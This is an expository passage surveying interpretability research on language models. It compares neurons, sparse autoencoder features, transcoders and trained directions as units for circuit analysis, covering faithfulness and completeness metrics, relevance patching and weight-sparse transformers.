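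Testing on new inputs exposes maps that have memorised their training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names absent from its training data, it scored low. Wu and colleagues criticise a second experiment by Makelov and colleagues for the same reason. Each direction in that experiment was trained to replace one fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, with one other. Success there may show only that a swap can force a particular answer. But Makelov and colleagues had tested the MLP direction for name order on sentences with new names, objects and wording, and its misleading effect generalised. This would be expected if the same disconnected and dormant directions are available for every input.

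An analyst can also check whether the activations and the weights give the same direction. For name order, Makelov and colleagues calculated which change in the residual stream would most shift the later heads' attention between the two names. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one DAS found, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The activations for the two name orders also separated clearly along both directions, and the earlier heads wrote to the DAS direction. These results connect the earlier heads that write the variable to the later heads that use it, without relying on the swap. Separation in the activations alone would be weak evidence. Wu and colleagues cite research on a larger GPT-2 model in which activations that correlated strongly with a concept had little or no effect on tasks involving it.

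A correct swap can create a vector that the network never produces. In the three-neuron network, the correct swap gives (1, 0, 5), although the first and third neurons are equal on every real input. Such a vector is a reason to check the result, but it doesn't show that the direction is wrong.

Rebuilding a network from its explanation is a stricter test if the explanation determines nearly all the weights. It did for the network with codewords, which also passed a test of swapping one codeword for another. Running a selected circuit by itself is a weaker test because the circuit keeps its original weights, and 85 circuits passed it for XOR. Provable bounds on accuracy don't single out one explanation either. If two rebuilt networks give the same outputs, the analyst needs an intervention for which their algorithms predict different results.

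Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose that researchers state the assumptions behind every causal claim, test at least one of them, and explain what would change if it failed. They examined ten interpretability papers and found that eight fully or partly treated a good test score as a substitute for such assumptions. None of the ten had a section on assumptions. A second audit of 30 papers also found no such sections, but its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so it is weak evidence about the papers' main text. The samples were also hand-picked. Under the proposal, researchers reporting a DAS result would state that they assume the variable lies in a linear subspace of a particular layer and the swap acts through a pathway the network normally uses.

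## Choosing units of analysis in language models

To propose a circuit in a language model, an analyst needs to choose the units that make it up. The main candidates are neurons, the entries of a learned dictionary, and directions fitted to labelled examples. For several years most researchers considered neurons the worst choice, but results from 2026 suggest that neurons were underrated, partly because researchers had measured them in the wrong place.

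### The older case against neurons

The case against using neurons as the unit of analysis rested largely on two results from 2023. In the first, GPT-4's short explanations of GPT-2's neurons worked well for only 1.7 percent of them. Anthropic then compared neurons with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in a one-layer transformer, rating both on a 14-point interpretability scale. The median SAE feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron.

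Cammarata, who started the GPT-2 project, argues in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that these results don't carry over to current models. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Most current models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron takes two weighted sums of its input, g and u. It passes g through a curve that is close to zero for negative values, then multiplies the result by u. The activation can therefore be strongly positive or negative, and the two poles may respond to different things. An analyst who treats both poles as one unit will find more polysemantic neurons than one who treats them separately.

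Cammarata acknowledges that his estimate also depends on how far down a neuron's range the analyst looks and on what counts as one job. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested descriptions of neurons in a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text 95 percent of the time. Random text is an easy comparison because it rarely resembles the description. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced it with activations simulated from its description. This recovered 73 percent of the recoverable damage, but only for strong activations.

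### Faithfulness and completeness

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many neurons a circuit needs, instead of rating neurons one at a time. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on a standard subject-verb agreement benchmark. For example, "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have", not "has". Each sentence has a counterpart with the subject switched between singular and plural.

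The researchers scored every unit's influence on the verb, kept the units with the highest scores, and set all the others to their average activations. They measured the result by m, the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong form. Two ratios then describe the circuit:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no units) / (m of the full model − m with no units)

completeness = (m without the circuit − m with no units) / (m of the full model − m with no units)

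"No units" means every unit under study is set to its average activation. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a low completeness score is good, despite the name.

Suppose the full model's logit for the correct verb is 5 higher than its logit for the incorrect one, and this difference falls to 1 when every unit is set to its average value. If the circuit alone gives a difference of 4.6, its faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. If the model without the circuit gives 1.4, the circuit's completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.1. Completeness matters because a model may have two separate routes to the same answer. A circuit that contains only one of them could have a faithfulness of 0.9, but removing it would change little, so its completeness would also be close to 0.9.

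### Measuring neurons at the right site

Earlier comparisons of neurons with SAE features treated the coordinates of the MLP output as neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the MLP activations, before the output matrix mixes them, and found circuits that were about 100 times smaller with the same faithfulness.

A circuit built from MLP activations can need fewer units than one built from MLP output coordinates. Suppose a neuron that detects plural subjects has an activation of 2 and writes along (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). It adds (1, 1, 1, 1) to the MLP output, so the first circuit needs one unit to carry this signal and the second needs four. In Llama 3.1 8B, each neuron writes to a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, so one neuron's contribution may be spread over thousands of units. The earlier baseline in effect tested the axes of the residual stream, which are only slightly better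 than arbitrary ones.

High-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers, while high-scoring neurons were spread throughout the model. The neurons' scores also included more extreme values, so a few neurons could account for more of the total effect.

Changing the site nearly closed the gap with SAEs. The rest of the gap came from the scoring method. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a unit's activation in steps from its value on the counterpart sentence to its value on the original. It averages the gradient over these steps and multiplies the average by the total change in activation. In a deep model the gradients are noisy, and ten steps require ten backward passes.

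Arora and colleagues replaced this with relevance patching (RelP), which needs one backward pass. RelP runs the model normally, then treats the attention weights, the normalisation factors and part of each neuron's gate as constants when it calculates gradients. It also halves the gradient at the product inside each gated neuron, because multiplying each input of a product uv by its gradient and adding the results would otherwise give 2uv, twice the output.

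With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, so neurons did as well as SAE features. The model has about 459,000 neurons, and the researchers count the same neuron at two tokens as two units. In the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, MLP activations again gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs and did about as well as SAEs.

These 200 neurons explain only part of agreement. The ablations apply only to the type of unit being studied, so attention heads still move information between the subject and the verb. The connections between neurons are also far less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80 percent faithfulness.

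The units in a small circuit may still be hard to interpret. One neuron in the agreement circuit had the automatic label "presence of the token 'podem'", a Portuguese word for "they can". Reading its strongest examples showed that its negative activations marked plural subjects in English, while its positive activations responded, less cleanly, to plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. The neuron's relevance to the task is clear to someone looking for it, but the label alone would not have revealed it.

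### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Subject-verb agreement can depend on a single variable, so it is a poor test of whether neurons can reveal intermediate steps. To test that, Arora and colleagues used questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Anthropic researchers had previously used learned features to find a "Texas" step between "Dallas" and "Austin" in one of their own models.

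In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, automatic tracing returned 257 neurons for this question. The researchers selected 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, for Dallas, Texas, states, capitals, "say a capital" and "say Austin". They multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer in the expected way for five groups, but did not change it for the states group. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state.

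Changing the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 such questions.

The case shows that neurons can represent a step the model never writes down, and that changing those neurons changes the answer. It is weaker evidence about how complete or clean the neuron circuit is, because the six groups matched categories known from the earlier research, most of the 257 neurons are not in any group, and the researchers chose a separate steering strength for each group.

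### Why researchers turned to transcoders

An SAE feature is usually a mixture of many neurons, so tracing it through an MLP requires accounting for the nonlinear function in each of them. In 2024, *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* proposed avoiding this by replacing the whole MLP with a transcoder, a wider network with few active entries. The connection between two transcoder features then splits into a fixed part, which comes from the weights, and a part that depends on the input. Transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

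Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing research extended this approach with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers. Anthropic also reported that neurons were worse than transcoders both at reconstructing the MLP's output and at preserving the model's predictions. Arora and colleagues object that, for this comparison, Anthropic selected neurons by activation size rather than by gradient-based scores.

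Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, repeated the comparison on Gemma 3 4B. They kept only the most active neurons in each layer, treating a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, and confirmed that this performed badly. But when they trained a single linear map to correct the output of the kept neurons, these preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did. Transcoders still reconstructed the MLP output more accurately, which suggests that some of what they reconstruct has little effect on the predictions.

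| Test | Neurons | Transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving the model's predictions | Better, with the linear correction | Worse |
| Reconstructing the MLP output | Worse | Better |
| Predicting labels from a few units | As good or better in all eight comparisons | As good or worse |
| Strongest example contains the target two-word phrase | Close to 0% | 75.6% |
| Interpretability of the strongest activations | Similar | Similar |
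| Interpretability over the full range of activations | Worse | Better |

The fourth row, on two-word phrases, shows the clearest advantage for transcoders. Neurons could distinguish text containing a given phrase from other text almost perfectly, but their strongest activations were nearly always on something else. A successful classifier would therefore have been misleading about what the neurons represent. Such phrases are common as a group but individually rare, and a dense model has too few neurons to have one for each.

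### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Transcoder features and neurons also overlap. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared each transcoder feature's input and output directions with those of every neuron. In 13 public transcoders, many features closely matched a single neuron in both directions. These "neuron features" were a minority of most dictionaries but accounted for about half or more of feature activations in the later layers of many models. They were rare in early layers.

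The rest of the dictionary was less stable. The researchers trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, starting from different random points. With 32,000 entries per dictionary, about 9,800 features appeared in both, and 7,600 of those matched a neuron. With a million entries, only about 22,000 appeared in both, so the larger dictionary added few stable features for its size. About half of those 22,000 did not match a neuron, so the neuron basis doesn't account for everything that transcoders learn reliably.

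Neuron features also explained nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with how the MLP responds to small changes in its input. On a scale where 1 is perfect alignment, the whole transcoder and the neuron features alone both scored about 0.3, while the other features scored about 0.05. Those other features may still be useful labels for activity that involves many neurons, but they poorly describe how the MLP computes its output.

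Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues described features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that track the number of characters in a line. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for similar features in Gemma 3 4B, seven of the eight clear examples followed the activation of a single neuron. In Llama, removing the contributions of neuron-aligned features reduced addition accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 percent, while removing those of less aligned features had no strong effect.

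Combinations of neurons are sometimes more useful units of analysis than single neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it activated three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 but no neuron dedicated to "red". Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons separated the colour from the neurons' other uses. The researchers consider this preliminary evidence of real polysemanticity that a transcoder can resolve.

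### Error terms, training costs and labelled directions

Comparing circuits by their number of units favors SAE features over neurons. An SAE reconstructs an activation vector x only approximately, so x equals the reconstruction plus an error e. A circuit that omits e cannot reproduce the model exactly, even if it includes every SAE feature. The benchmark that Arora and colleagues used therefore lets a circuit include e as a single unit. But e is a vector with one number for each dimension of the layer, and it comes with no description of what it represents. This one unit can carry as much information as thousands of neurons, which makes SAE circuits look smaller and more interpretable than they are. Neurons leave no such error because they are part of the original model.

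A separate SAE must also be trained for each site, and large ones take a lot of compute. Even a modest set may contain more units than the model has neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B with about 16,000 entries per layer, or 425,984 in total, compared with the model's 239,616 MLP neurons. Sparsity makes the search easier, however, because only about 10,700 to 31,100 entries differed between the two inputs on any example, so the rest received a score of zero.

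If an analyst already knows which property to look for and has labelled examples, a direction trained on those examples is often better than either kind of unit. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons to detect harmful text without training a classifier. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. The neurons' output directions changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. However, trained directions need labels, so they can't replace an open-ended search for the parts of a circuit.

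### Training models with readable neurons

Another option is to change the model so that its neurons are easier to read. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually increasing the proportion of zeros. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread one concept over many residual stream coordinates, which the researchers call channels.

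The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, they removed as many units as they could while keeping the loss at 0.15, then counted the remaining connections. Circuits in a sparse model were on average about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall loss.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has four main parts:

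1. A neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quotation mark of either kind.
2. A second neuron in that MLP is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first signal to find the opening mark.
4. The same head copies the second signal to the current position, where it determines which mark the model predicts.

The complete diagram has 12 units and 9 connections. The researchers could check it by hand, though they estimate that interpreting each of their three circuits took about a day.

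Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and compares the average with a threshold. The average falls as the list grows, which led to the prediction that the model would fail on long nested lists. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and a nested list has two open brackets. After 10 tokens the average is 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. After 40 tokens it is 0.05, so the model should wrongly close only one. When Gao and colleagues tried longer lists, the full model made this mistake. Dense models of similar ability failed on the same inputs. A successful prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence than a small circuit alone, because the researchers had not used those inputs to find the circuit.

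Later research also examined the neurons and weights of such models. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) searched a weight-sparse model for neurons that mark 16 categories of text. It found such neurons for every category, and they often separated the categories about ten times as much as SAE features did. The SAE features came from a different setting, so this is not a controlled comparison. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models.

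Making the weights sparser while keeping the total number of parameters fixed produced smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both. But Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to reach the capabilities of the best models. In a post with the same title as the paper, leogao (2025) says the main goal is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3.

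Sparse models might also help explain existing dense ones. The researchers trained a sparse model with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of a dense model and back at every layer. They then trained combinations of sparse and dense layers to reproduce the dense model's predictions. The results are preliminary, and the sparse model is still a substitute for the dense one, so it has the same weakness as a transcoder.

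### Few neurons per task, many tasks per neuron

A small circuit shows that a few units are enough for a particular behaviour on particular inputs, but those units may also do other things. Even in the weight-sparse model, the quotation-mark circuit uses only 9 of the 41 connections that its four main components have to the rest of the network. Some of these components also respond to other things in ordinary code.

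*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model, help the model add numbers and answer questions about hours, months and weekdays. This range of tasks shows that the neurons perform an operation the model uses for several kinds of content, though an analyst who had studied only sums might have called them number neurons.

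A neuron may also have one effect on the output while responding to unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a Llama neuron that promotes the word "John" both in text about a password cracker called John the Ripper and in text about who wrote the Gospel of John. Sorting its inputs by topic makes the neuron look polysemantic, even though it has the same effect on the output both times. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

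Shilov and colleagues looked for groups of neurons that recur across many tasks, without choosing the tasks in advance. They recorded the most influential neurons in Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts and grouped those that appeared together unusually often. One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, promotes words that start with a vowel when the previous word is "an".

They measured the group's effect by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical. Removing the six neurons changed the predictions greatly, with a median divergence of 4.99. In another test, they kept the six neurons and four others that rank among the most influential on more than 20 percent of all prompts, and removed every other MLP neuron in the same six layers. The median divergence was only 0.053. All attention heads and the MLPs in the other 26 layers worked normally.

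The group was necessary, but no single neuron in it was. On prompts where the group passed both tests, removing any one neuron left the average divergence between 0.06 and 0.07. One neuron could produce most of the group's effect alone, but two others could largely replace it. In a group that copies names from earlier text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Ablating neurons one at a time would therefore reveal the name-copying mechanism but miss the first one.

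Groups of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 percent of new prompts, compared with 3 percent for a random baseline. The other prompts may depend on larger groups, or the search may have missed small ones. The search considered only the last token of each prompt, and each round of grouping assigned a neuron to one group even though the neuron might belong to several.

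The number of neurons needed for a single task also differs greatly from the number needed for the model's predictions in general. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations from the part of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that routes each token to a few small MLPs, called experts, and the loss rose by only 2.9 percent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same increase in loss in 23 models and counted the neurons each had to keep for every token.

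| Gemma 3 model | Share of neurons kept | Neurons kept per token |
|---|---|---|
| 270 million parameters | 37.9% | About 14,000 |
| 27 billion parameters | 21.5% | About 286,000 |

In all four dense families, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, also counting an expert that is active on every token raises the share kept under their rule from about 8 to 18 percent. About 200 neurons may be enough for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, but dense models of similar size needed far more to predict ordinary text in this test, about 105,000 per token in OLMo 7B and 170,000 in Granite 8B.
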